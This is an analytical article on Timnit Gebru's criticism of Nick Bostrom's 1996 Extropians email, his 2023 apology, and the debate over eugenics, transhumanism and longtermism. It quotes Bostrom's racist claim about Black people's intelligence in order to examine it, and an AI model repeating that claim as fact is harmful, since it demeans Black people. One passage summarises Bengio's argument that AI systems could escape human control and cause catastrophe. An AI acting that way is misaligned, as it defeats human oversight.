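# Timnit Gebru's response to Nick Bostrom's 1996 email and his 2023 apology

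## The 1996 email and the 2023 apology

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at the University of Oxford, published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996 as a 23-year-old graduate student in London. The artificial intelligence researcher Timnit Gebru condemned both the email and the apology. The dispute soon widened to include whether the ideas Bostrom later became known for carry on the tradition of eugenics.

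Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. He introduced the concept of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Gebru, whom TIME named among its 100 most influential people of 2022, was using Twitter to criticise the movement around him well before the email came out. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian, found the email. Torres held many of Bostrom's views until about 2019 and now attacks them. Anders Sandberg, a long-time collaborator of Bostrom's, defended him.

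Bostrom had sent the email to the Extropians list, an unmoderated mailing list for followers of extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespan, intelligence and other capacities far beyond present limits. The list dates from 1991, according to *The Extropian Creed*. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* records about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over eight years, and names Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange among the members.

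Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, and protecting it from catastrophe, is a key moral priority. It developed largely within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. *Remarks about longtermism* recounts that the philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, about two decades after the email.

"Eugenics" has two senses, and people in this dispute often misunderstand each other because they use different ones. It commonly means trying to improve a population's heritable traits, historically often by coercion and on racist grounds. Nazi Germany forcibly sterilised more than 400,000 people, as Torres recalls in Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*. Bioethicists also speak of "liberal eugenics", in which parents choose genetic selection or enhancement without state coercion. Parents who screen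 embryos during IVF practise eugenics only in the second sense.

### The thread on giving offence

Bostrom's email was part of an argument about public relations. In August 1996 a list member named David Musick told sceptics of transhumanism that they could keep their limitations, but that they would ultimately cease to exist because of them. Max More (1996), the president of the Extropy Institute, wrote on 20 August that he understood the point but such wording would put up "mental barriers". He had just read reactions on a public forum of the website HotWired, where people were again calling the Extropians a cult.

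Musick (1996) replied the next day that he had meant to offend. He thought that an offended reader starts to care about the discussion, and that the writer can then calm the reader and get them to listen. A day later, in *Offending People's Minds*, he qualified this by recommending blunt ideas, not personal insults. Another member, Sarah Marr (1996), saw no use in either. She argued that readers who can take a provocation as an intellectual challenge would have listened to a sound argument anyway, and that the rest will get angry.

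Bostrom, who then signed himself Niklas, joined the discussion at this point with *Re: Offending People's Minds* (1996). He began by saying that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that the more repugnant a formulation was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and he added, "I like that sentence and think it is true."

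Bostrom then wrote that he had recently come to believe most people would think him a racist for saying this, by which he meant someone who disliked black people and thought it fair to treat them badly. He denied both. Based on his reading, he thought it "probable that black people have a lower average IQ than mankind in general", and he thought that IQ correlates highly with what people ordinarily call being smart or stupid. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about the facts.

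Bostrom's explanation makes a weaker claim than the sentence it explains. The claim is hedged and concerns an average, and he did not attribute the supposed difference to any cause, whether genes, poverty or schooling. But he also defined a racist narrowly, in terms of ill will and unfair treatment. Under that definition, merely believing that black people are less intelligent, as he had just said he did, would not make someone a racist.

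Bostrom then wrote that, to most people, his example seems synonymous with a declaration of hatred for "those bloody [slur]". He typed the slur in full and followed it with four exclamation marks. He was using it to illustrate how he expected others to hear his example, not to describe anyone himself. That matters to what he meant, but he could have made his point without the slur.

He ended by advising Musick that many people on the list, himself included, would appreciate "unabashed objectivity", but that it might work less well on people "out there". He thought it "laudable if you accustom people to the offensiveness of truth", so long as Musick was ready for some personal damage. One commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* said that Bostrom was at least being edgy while arguing against edginess. This is half right. He did counsel caution,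 but because provocation may fail and may hurt the person who provokes. He did not give harm to black people as a reason, and he counted his example among the offensive truths.

Marr (1996) immediately objected that nobody can claim to be purely objective while choosing words for the repugnance they cause, and that "stupid" is far too emotive to carry a neutral claim. She also worried about "collateral damage to Extropianism as a whole". A week later another member, Eric Watt Forste (1996), told Bostrom that he had no problem with freeing claims about "the statistics of human psychology" from their emotional associations, but doubted that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Both correspondents criticized the manner of the email, but neither disputed its claim about average IQ in these replies.

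### The date, and the first apology

Bostrom's email is dated 24 August 1996 in the list archive, and the messages around it, from More's on 20 August to Forste's on the 31st, are from the same month. Bostrom's own "26 years ago", written in January 2023, is also consistent with 1996. Later commentators have sometimes misdated the email to 1995 or 1997.

The exact day is slightly less certain. Marr quoted the email as sent at 15:53 GMT on 24 August, but the archive dates her reply to the 23rd, so one of the computers involved had the wrong date. In a further reply, Marr dated Bostrom's next message "25/08/95", which may have misled someone about the year. She also misspelled both his names in that line, so the "95" seems most likely to be a typo.

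The email's date gives some indication of what Bostrom had been reading, although he named no sources. A psychologist in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion pointed out that 1996 came just after the height of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray on intelligence, class and race. In 1996, the psychologist added, a committee of the American Psychological Association reported differences between groups in average test scores but found the reasons unclear, so the differences did not show a genetic cause.

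Bostrom has said that he apologised for the email within 24 hours of writing it, but the surviving messages from the following days show him defending his language. On 25 August, about 22 hours after the email according to the headers, he answered Marr's complaint about the word "stupid" by suggesting that if people used it as though it were not emotive, "the emotive connotation might wear off". Marr replied that outsiders could not neutralise a word in this way; gay people had reclaimed "queer" by applying it to themselves. Another correspondent, Sunah Cherwin, remarked that Bostrom could pick precisely the word he wanted. In his reply on the 26th, Bostrom asked why anyone should insist on provocative terms when a dry technical vocabulary existed, and answered that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". On the 30th he was still explaining the original sentence,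 and wondered whether readers had mistaken "Blacks are" for "All blacks are".

None of this disproves Bostrom's claim that he apologised. Marr quoted only two sentences of the message of 25 August, and Bostrom could have apologised elsewhere in it, in another post, or privately. He could also have apologised for the slur while standing by "stupid", since his later messages defend only that word. But for now his statement is the only evidence of the first apology, and if he did apologise, he still went on defending the example.

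### How the email came out

The email had been in a public web archive since at least 2002. According to Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres found it in 2022 while preparing a series of articles on longtermism and eugenics. Unsure whether it was genuine, Torres wrote to everyone in the thread, and one of them confirmed that Bostrom had written it. Torres also wrote to Sandberg, an old acquaintance from conferences on existential risk, who thought the email was probably authentic. Sandberg then "apparently" alerted Bostrom.

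That last step is Torres's inference, as the word "apparently" indicates, and Torres is the only source for the correspondence with the participants and with Sandberg. Bostrom confirmed the outline without giving names in *Apology for an Old Email*, where he wrote that he had "caught wind that somebody has been digging through the archives" for embarrassing material and that he wanted to get ahead of a smear campaign. The Editorial Board's *Nick Bostrom's perfect congruence with bigotry* says he learned that Torres in particular had the email. He may well have known this, but he did not write it. He published first, and most readers encountered the email in his apology.

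### What Bostrom apologised for

Bostrom's apology is dated 9 January 2023. He began by describing the mailing list, which he remembered as noisy, with occasional interesting ideas and much that was silly, mistaken or offensive. He thought it would probably have been best if all the words posted there had been "buried and forgotten". He then reproduced the email. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* noted that he left the slur unredacted.

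Bostrom repudiated the email as a whole but did not address its claims one by one. He wrote, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email from 26 years ago", and added that it "does not accurately represent my views, then or now". He called the use of a racial slur repulsive and apologised "unreservedly". He never stated whether he still thought it probable that black people have a lower average IQ, and The Daily Beast observed that he did not explicitly apologise for that part. The words "then or now" are also puzzling, because in 1996 he had written that he thought the sentence true. He did not explain them, but perhaps he meant that the crude sentence had never captured the hedged belief behind it.

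Bostrom wrote that his "actual views" were that provocative styles of communication have their place, but not like this. He also thought it "deeply unfair" that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He called this a huge moral travesty and said he had given many thousands of pounds to charities that work against it, including GiveDirectly, the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network.

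On the third point, he asked whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability but declined to take a position. He said the question was outside his expertise and didn't particularly interest him, and that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role "in addition to environmental factors". (Epigenetic factors are changes in how genes work that don't alter the DNA sequence.) He therefore took it as given that environment matters and left open whether anything else does. In the email, he had made a claim about averages but had not discussed causes.

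The apology also discussed eugenics. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, remarked that the word does not seem to occur in the original email. Bostrom asked himself whether he supported eugenics and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He wrote that some of the worst atrocities of the last century had taken place under that banner. He also discussed the term's broader sense in academic bioethics, which covers practices such as letting prospective parents use genetic screening during IVF, already established in Britain and the United States. He would favour some uses and oppose others. He broadly supported wide parental choice, including for some procedures that enhance a child's traits rather than treat a disease, and listed several of his own publications on the ethics of enhancement.

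Bostrom did not say why he brought this up, but the circumstances suggest a reason. Matthew Gault and Jordan Pearson (2023), in Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, recalled that he had once listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks and reported that critics had already called this concern eugenicist. The phrase refers to supposed reproductive trends that make traits judged desirable, such as intelligence, less common. Gebru had repeatedly described longtermism on Twitter as "rooted in eugenics". Bostrom expected hostile use of the email and could easily have foreseen that critics would read it together with his published work, so he may have been responding to the article he feared as well as to the email.

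### Sandberg's thread

On 11 January Sandberg linked to the apology in a Twitter thread. Habiba Islam (2023) writes in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that he did so on Bostrom's behalf. In the main lines of the thread, preserved in Torres's article, Sandberg wrote that the email did not represent Bostrom's views and behaviour as he had seen them in the 25 years he had known him. He also argued that the email had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context", and that judging old writings by current standards causes problems.

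His testimony about Bostrom's character deserves some weight because the two had worked closely together. But it goes back only 25 years from January 2023, to about 1998, so it doesn't cover what Bostrom believed when he wrote the email in 1996.

People who remembered the period immediately disputed the argument about changing standards. One, who was Bostrom's age and had taken part in many free-wheeling philosophical discussions, answered that such an email "would have been shockingly racist at any point in my life". Another, who had been a student in Britain in the mid-1990s, found it "just as offensive then as it is now". Torres chose these replies, so they are not a survey of opinion in 1996. The thread from August of that year is better evidence that the email was offensive at the time. Bostrom picked his example because it was repugnant and predicted that most people would hear hatred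 in it, and a fellow Extropian objected almost at once. Sandberg may be right that the email offends more people now, or offends them more deeply, but Bostrom knew when he wrote it that it was offensive. Gebru thought the apology and Sandberg's thread were worse than the email itself.

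## What Gebru said about the email and the apology

Gebru gave her reason in a tweet, writing that the apology and the thread were "what they came up with in preparation for publicity". The tweet survives because Torres quoted it in Truthdig later that month. Torres is her ally, but used square brackets to mark the only change to her wording, which clarifies whose thread she meant.

In 1996 Bostrom was a student writing to a list where he expected many readers to like his bluntness. In 2023 he and Sandberg were established academics addressing the public, with their reputations at stake. Gebru presumably thought that if this was the best they could do when they knew everyone would be reading, it was harder to excuse than a message Bostrom wrote quickly at 23.

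A prepared public statement is reasonable evidence of someone's judgement but poor evidence of what they believe, because people choose their words more carefully when they expect strangers to read them. Bostrom's email is revealing largely because he wasn't being careful. So "worse" in Gebru's tweet makes most sense as "less excusable". She also assumed that Bostrom and Sandberg had prepared properly, but Torres, in the same article, called the apology sloppily written and full of typos, which suggests haste. And her "they" attributes to both men an argument that only Sandberg made, that changing standards had made the email more offensive.

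### The talks on eugenics and AGI

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when Google fired her after she refused to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In early 2023 she gave several talks linking eugenics to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, or AGI). She spoke at SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning), at Stanford on 15 February, and by video to Middlebury College on 24 April.

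Several Middlebury students wrote up what they heard Gebru say. Macalintal (2023), in *Learning from Timnit Gebru*, reports that Gebru divided eugenics into two waves. In the first, eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by removing traits they thought undesirable. In the second, people would design their children, guided by assumptions about who inherits intelligence. According to Canonigo (2023), in *Learning from Timnit Gebru*, Gebru stressed that eugenics neither began nor ended with the Nazis. She placed TESCREAL in the second wave. She and Torres use this acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle.

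At Stanford, Gebru told about 150 people that transhumanism is inherently discriminatory, because anyone who defines what an enhanced human is like is also ranking everyone else. She also argued that eugenicists and AGI's promoters both talk of utopia and apocalypse. The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* (2023) quotes her as calling the attempt to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice". She wanted engineers to build "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead.

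No part of this argument depends on the email, and nothing in the written accounts of the talks suggests that she used it. If she did, she probably wanted to show the attitudes of a man whom many of AGI's promoters admire.

Gebru probably didn't show Bostrom's email at Middlebury. Four students wrote about what she presented there, and none of them mentions it. Gallop (2023), in *Learning from Timnit Gebru*, recalls tweets and papers by proponents of AGI, but no email. Macalintal, Canonigo and Ellingwood (2023), in *A Discussion of AI, Eugenics, and Their Risky Futures*, don't mention one either. Short summaries leave things out, but an email like Bostrom's would be hard to forget. The Stanford Daily's reporter didn't mention the email either, but a single news report is much weaker evidence about what she showed at Stanford. Torres, too, had at first meant the email to serve "a merely background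 function" in the Truthdig article.

### Warning about AGI and building it

On 6 April, Mike Solana attacked Gebru in the newsletter Pirate Wires (2023) for her reaction to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a moratorium on AI training. He thought it strange that she criticised the letter, since she ostensibly wanted a moratorium too, and he attributed her criticism to ego. She had said that the letter "fearmongered", which he found incredible from someone who had recently implied that AGI is rooted in genocidal aspirations. He also said that she "endlessly attacks" Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone and had just proposed that states should be ready to bomb rogue data centres.

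A simpler explanation than ego for Gebru's view of the letter is that she wanted less AI development but thought the letter gave the wrong reasons for it. She and her colleagues published a response that asked for attention to other harms, including synthetic text polluting the supply of information, the exploitation of workers, and face recognition that leads to false accusations.

Yudkowsky is a harder case because his proposal is clearly not a plan to build AGI, yet the TESCREAL acronym groups people who warn about AGI with people who are building it. Gebru appears never to have replied to Solana directly, but she explained the grouping at a live event with Torres later in 2023, transcribed in full in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* There she called the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". In her account, Elon Musk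 and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, which explicitly aimed to build AGI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then described both utopia and catastrophe as possible outcomes. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others became alarmed and founded OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic. Each alarm about AGI, as she told it, led to another company trying to build it. Torres added that the "doomers" and the "accelerationists" want much the same future, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way.

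This is a good answer about the founders of these companies. It also fits some of the movement around them, since 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, has advertised jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. But it doesn't justify treating everyone who warns about AGI in the same way. Someone who hopes for a safe superintelligence one day but wants everyone to stop building now is not taking part in the race. Gebru was also wrong to say that Musk announced his own AI company the day after signing the pause letter. The letter came out in March, and he announced xAI in July.

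### The thread about Yoshua Bengio

Gebru's fullest statement about the email is a thread from May 2023. A complete copy of the version she posted on Mastodon, a social network, survives. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quoted the Twitter version on 24 May. She was criticizing Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the researchers journalists call the godfathers of AI, who had just published a blog post about AI systems that escape human control.

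Gebru wrote that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle and was "prominently citing people like Nick Bostrom". She then pasted in the 1996 email and, to her credit, included all of it, even the lines where Bostrom denied disliking black people and said he might be wrong about the facts.

Gebru claimed that Bostrom said plainly in the email what he otherwise puts in "scholarspeak". She called his writing on dysgenic pressures worse than the email, called the apology "even worse", and said that he had suffered no consequences. She also put her own paraphrase, "stupider than mankind as a whole", in quotation marks, although Bostrom had written of a "lower average IQ than mankind in general". The alteration was unnecessary because his own example sentence was crude enough.

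She made a much larger claim about the field, calling its "entire foundation" the most racist she had ever seen. Her evidence was that its leading figures keep citing Bostrom, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged Bostrom's influence. The email doesn't support that claim, because it is evidence about what one student thought in 1996. To show that research on AI risk has a racist foundation, she would have to show that its arguments depend on beliefs about race, or that the people who make them commonly hold such beliefs. People of Color in Tech also reports that Altman praised *Superintelligence*, but the book is about machines, so his praise doesn't show either of these things.

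In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio reasons that human-level intelligence in a computer is possible because brains are biological machines. He adds that a computer with human learning abilities would soon outdo people, since it could copy itself and pool what the copies learn. If its goals did not strictly include human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm. Bengio doesn't appeal to Bostrom at any of these steps. He accepts at the outset that governments must protect the public from discrimination and bias, and he lists racism among the hatreds that might lead someone to build a rogue AI on purpose.

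So "fully align" is an overstatement, but Gebru's remarks at the Truthdig event help to explain why she put it so strongly. She had known Bengio for a long time, and his brother had been her manager. She said he had not belonged to "that bundle" until he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". She took the citation as a sign that he had changed sides.

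Gebru said that before trying to save humanity, researchers should start "cleaning your own damn house" and stop giving a platform to people whose ideologies threaten those alive now.

### Did Bostrom call anyone the slur?

After quoting the example sentence, Gebru, who is Black, wrote of Bostrom that "then he proceeds to call us the N word", where "us" means Black people. Whether her description is right depends on the distinction philosophers draw between using a word and mentioning it. For example, a person uses the name "Paris" when saying that Paris is crowded, but only mentions it when saying that "Paris" has five letters.

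On the wording of the email, Bostrom mentioned the slur: it stands in a sentence that he put in his listeners' heads and disowned.

Critics have replied that this lets him off too easily. In their view, he used the slur rather than merely mentioning it, because he made up a hateful sentence to make his own look like sober honesty. He wasn't discussing the word's history or analysing someone else's quotation. Many people would add that a slur wounds even when it is quoted, particularly if the writer had no need to spell it out. The apology doesn't settle whether he used the slur or mentioned it, because Bostrom called what he had done "the invocation of a racial slur", which could mean either.

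The critics are persuasive about Bostrom's motives, but their point doesn't make Gebru's sentence accurate. Calling people by a slur means applying it to them, and Bostrom did not do that, however badly he chose his illustration. He did assert in his own voice that black people are more stupid than white people, which Gebru had quoted accurately a few words earlier.

### Whether a citation is an endorsement

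Gebru's complaint against Bengio raises the question of whether scholars should cite people who have behaved badly, which philosophers had already debated about much worse men. Leiter (2018), in *Academic Ethics*, advises scholars to cite relevant work regardless of what its author has done. His examples are Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic and a vicious anti-Semite, and Martin Heidegger, a Nazi.

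The Frege case seems to support this advice. A logician who builds on Frege should tell readers where the ideas came from, because leaving out his name would mislead them without undoing any of the harm of anti-Semitism. Nobody supposes that the logician shares Frege's opinion of Jews. Likewise, someone who argues that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous should acknowledge that Bostrom argued it earlier, and doing so doesn't mean accepting his views about race.

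The best case for Gebru's side starts from the fact that citations do more than record intellectual debts. They also give an author standing and help determine whom a field treats as an authority. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks argues that scientists should marginalise racist colleagues and racist research because of the racism itself. Other philosophers of science had said that race scientists forfeit their place by ignoring criticism. Hicks thinks this is the wrong reason, since a race scientist who answered every critic would still be denying that people are equals and would still give violent movements cover and recruiting material. Hicks therefore cites critics of such research instead of citing it directly.

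That refusal covers racist research, so it would extend to Bostrom's arguments about machines only if racism had shaped them. Hicks goes further and argues for marginalising racist scientists themselves, but applying that argument to Bostrom would require knowing what he believes now, which he only partly explained in his apology.

*Why would we want to call people great thinkers* (2018), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, takes a middle position. It allows that one can take up somebody's ideas without endorsing their views, but treats calling the person "great" or a "genius" as a different matter. Gebru's complaint is closer to this objection to praise than to a charge of endorsement. She objected that Bengio cited Bostrom "prominently" and that the field keeps featuring him, and a researcher can credit an argument without presenting its author as a great thinker.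 Her more serious charge is that Bostrom's views on race and his work on risk can't be separated in the way that Frege's logic and his anti-Semitism can. She based this on Bostrom's publications, chiefly what he wrote about dysgenic pressures.

The email became less important to her case. She and Torres discussed Bostrom's career at the Truthdig event, where Torres called him a "neo-eugenicist", but neither mentioned the email. She appears not to have publicly discussed the email or the apology in 2025 or 2026. In August 2025, her institute's web page on the argument, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, linked to her paper with Torres, a 40-minute talk and an article she wrote for Wired about effective altruism, but did not mention the email.

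## Bostrom's later writings and the history of transhumanism as evidence of eugenics

Truthdig published Torres's article on longtermism and eugenics on 23 January 2023. The article opens with the email, which Torres called "my point of departure" in a sequel, Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*. But the article's argument is mainly about what Bostrom and his associates wrote later and where transhumanism came from.

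In the Truthdig article, Torres allows that a single statement shouldn't define a career, and that a person can say something racist without being a racist. But Torres finds it "difficult to avoid the conclusion" that Bostrom still thinks white people are more intelligent than black people, because he didn't retract the claim in his apology and kept returning to intelligence and fertility in his publications.

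Torres also cites people around Bostrom. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu relied on *The Bell Curve* for a chapter linking IQ to poverty, crime and births outside marriage. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many effective altruists revere, wrote in a leaked email that "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ in traits like intelligence for genetic reasons, is "probably partially correct". Torres claims that influential longtermists express or tolerate such views, not that every longtermist holds them. Torres also calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids", arguing that eugenicists developed transhumanism and longtermists absorbed it.

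According to Truthdig, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing the series that began with this article. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, is about what motivates the race to build AGI. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Anuja Jaiswal (2025) explains that they trace the first of the two waves of eugenics Gebru described in her talks to Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and the second to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven TESCREAL ideologies exemplify this second wave. They point to the ideologies' common ancestors and members, their visions of utopia and apocalypse, their discriminatory attitudes, and the billionaires who finance them.

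The paper almost certainly cites Bostrom's email, but as one example among several. Globaia reports in a digest of the paper that Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. The digest doesn't identify the messages, but the year and subject match his email, and the source it gives is a 2023 article by Torres, very likely the one in Truthdig. The paper's thesis doesn't depend on the email, since it concerns the motives of a whole industry.

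### The 2002 passage on dysgenic pressures

Torres's main evidence is a passage in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper in which Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk. He listed 23 scenarios, including four catch-alls for the unforeseen, and sorted them into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, humans survive but never develop into "posthumanity". Dysgenic pressures are the third of five crunches, after resource exhaustion and a world government or other static society that halts progress.

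The entry is less than 200 words. Bostrom suggested that an advanced society may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people. He observed that in some places intellectual achievement seemed to go with lower fertility, and speculated that over a long time "we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species". Torres's quotation ends here, but the entry then explains why this probably won't matter. Bostrom wrote that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, though he added that it was unsettled whether people had really become more capable. He expected that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence, health and long life. And he thought natural evolution so slow that "other developments will have made the issue moot". He also considered crunches in general much less probable than bangs, and advised readers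 not to give them "a dominant role in our thinking".

These omissions would lead a Truthdig reader to think that Bostrom was warning of a danger, when he was mostly explaining why there was no need to worry. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had earlier accused Torres of quoting longtermists selectively. Torres reproduced her whole text in *A Harmful Idea*, with rebuttals in between, and pointed out that she was defending her boss. Readers should know that, but it doesn't make her charge false, and the charge fits Torres's later use of the 2002 passage.

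Even in full, the passage gives critics some grounds for concern. Bostrom dismissed the danger because it was too slow, without calling it a misconception, and one of the developments he mentioned was itself a form of liberal eugenics. He put "dysgenic" in quotation marks, but the old eugenicists used the word routinely, and such fears helped to justify immigration controls, bans on interracial marriage and forced sterilisation. In California alone, officials sterilised some 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979. Bostrom was also selective about which risks he listed. He left supervolcanoes and a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to end the world, so he evidently thought that dysgenic pressures deserved at least a mention.

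The passage doesn't mention race. Torres suspects a racial meaning in the words "in some places", because white people tended to have fewer children than other groups when Bostrom was writing. The suspicion is understandable given Bostrom's email six years earlier. But highly educated people often have fewer children than their less educated neighbours of the same race, so the words make sense without a racial meaning.

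Torres could have emphasized the word "posthumanity" more. Bostrom built a transhumanist goal into his classification of existential risks. If humans lived on happily for millions of years but never became posthuman, he would have counted this as a crunch and therefore as an existential catastrophe. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the field, likewise describes the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist, with longtermism behind the second. The field therefore does descend from transhumanism, and showing this doesn't require guessing what Bostrom meant by "some places".

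Gebru went further than Torres and said that raising awareness of dysgenic pressures was Bostrom's "entire career". This is plainly wrong. Even in the 2002 paper he wrote far more about nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, and his best-known book is about machines. Bostrom (2009) did return to fertility, using the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control. He wrote that human evolution is continuing, "probably at an unusually fast pace", which is slightly at odds with his earlier view that it is too slow to matter. But his point was that a population could eventually outgrow its resources, as Thomas Malthus had warned, not that it would become less intelligent. It is fair to say that the genetics of intelligence was a recurring interest of his, and that he thought more intelligence would be good.

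### IQ, fertility and embryo selection

In a 2017 book chapter, Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that "IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". Torres looked up the three papers they cited, which date from the 1970s and 1980s. One of them reports that black people scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than white people on vocabulary tests, which its authors considered a good measure of general intelligence. They also thought earlier researchers had failed to find a negative relationship between intelligence and fertility partly because they had left out "nonwhites", who on average had more children and lower scores.

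This is Torres's best textual evidence on race. In that paper, the correlation Bostrom and Sandberg wanted depends partly on a comparison between racial groups, which a careful reader would have noticed. Torres describes nothing comparable in the other two. The citation still doesn't establish what Bostrom believes, because scholars routinely cite a paper for one finding without accepting the rest. A correlation between test scores and family size also doesn't show why the scores differ, since schooling or poverty could explain the gap as well as genes could. The more obvious fault is that studies several decades old are weak support for a claim about societies in 2017.

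The third publication is a 2014 paper on embryo selection that Bostrom wrote with Carl Shulman. In the procedure it describes, a laboratory picks the embryos whose genetic markers predict the highest intelligence. It then uses their stem cells to produce a new generation of embryos, without waiting for the first to grow into adults, and selects again. According to Torres's summary, ten rounds could raise IQ by as much as 130 points.

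That number depends on generous assumptions. Scientists would have to know which genetic variants raise IQ, and they would have to turn stem cells into working human eggs and sperm, which nobody had done when Shulman and Bostrom were writing. Gaining 130 points in ten rounds also requires an average of 13 points a round. Later rounds would probably yield less than the first, because selection would gradually use up the useful variation in the original embryos, so 130 is an upper limit. It also isn't clear what an IQ of 230 would mean, since IQ tests rank people against one another and nobody has scored anywhere near that on a properly calibrated test.

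Choosing embryos for their intelligence is eugenics in the liberal sense, and Bostrom said in his apology that he broadly supports parents' freedom to make such choices. Defenders of liberal eugenics think this freedom separates it morally from the older kind. Californian officials forcibly sterilised people, whereas a couple choosing among their own embryos takes away no one's ability to have children. Torres, however, expects that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, societies would become more uniform, less free and more unequal, an outcome "more or less indistinguishable" from what the old eugenicists wanted.

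The worry about inequality is reasonable. If embryo selection worked and were expensive, rich families would use it first, and other parents might feel they had to follow. But this is a prediction about a market, and a government could subsidise or restrict the procedure. A woman whom the state had sterilised had no comparable remedy. Torres's reply is a good reason to be careful with embryo selection, but it doesn't show that voluntary selection would be as bad as forced sterilisation.

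### Julian Huxley and the Extropians

The historical part of the argument relies heavily on Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Huxley wrote that once enough people believed in transhumanism, the human species would "at last be consciously fulfilling its real destiny". Torres finds almost the same words in *The Precipice*, by the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord. Ord wants humanity to fulfil its long-term potential, and expects this to involve our "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today".

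It is fair to cite Huxley as evidence that eugenics and transhumanism share an aim, because he wanted humanity to improve itself deliberately, and so do transhumanists today. An idea's origin doesn't settle its merit, however. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and nobody supposes that a scientist who calculates one is practising eugenics. That comparison is limited, because transhumanism is itself a purpose, while correlation is a tool that people can use for any purpose.

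It is much harder to use Huxley as evidence that transhumanists and eugenicists share a prejudice. By Torres's own account, Huxley watched the rise of the Nazis in the 1930s and concluded that eugenicists should reject racism. He remained a eugenicist for decades afterwards. His career suggests that someone can still want to improve the species after giving up the racial doctrine, at least officially.

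According to DAIR's page about the First Monday paper, its thesis is that the thinking behind much of the drive for AGI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics and that, "as a result", racism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people trying to build it. But an Extropian in the 1990s could have acquired racist beliefs from *The Bell Curve* or from his neighbours, rather than from Huxley. To support "as a result", Gebru and Torres would need to trace the attitudes themselves from the eugenicists to the Extropians, and not only the word "transhumanism" and its aim.

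Some Extropians certainly held such attitudes. A member who called himself Den Otter ended a message by wishing for "the separation of the white and black races". In 1997 the Extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology declared on their website, and in a pamphlet for new students, that the average student from an "underrepresented" minority there was less intelligent and ambitious than the other students. Some members objected to Den Otter, as some had objected to Bostrom. Torres's examples are too few to show what most of the list's members thought, but they show that Bostrom's email was not an isolated case. Globaia also mentions a message from a member who feared that the media would brand transhumanists as racists and neo-Nazis, which is weaker evidence because people who have been unfairly accused worry about that too.

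Transhumanists can point to texts that reject racism outright. In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom called racism "unacceptable". The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which he wrote, condemns the coercion in the old eugenics programmes and rejects "the racialist and classist assumptions on which they were based". Torres answers that the movement's conduct contradicts its declarations.

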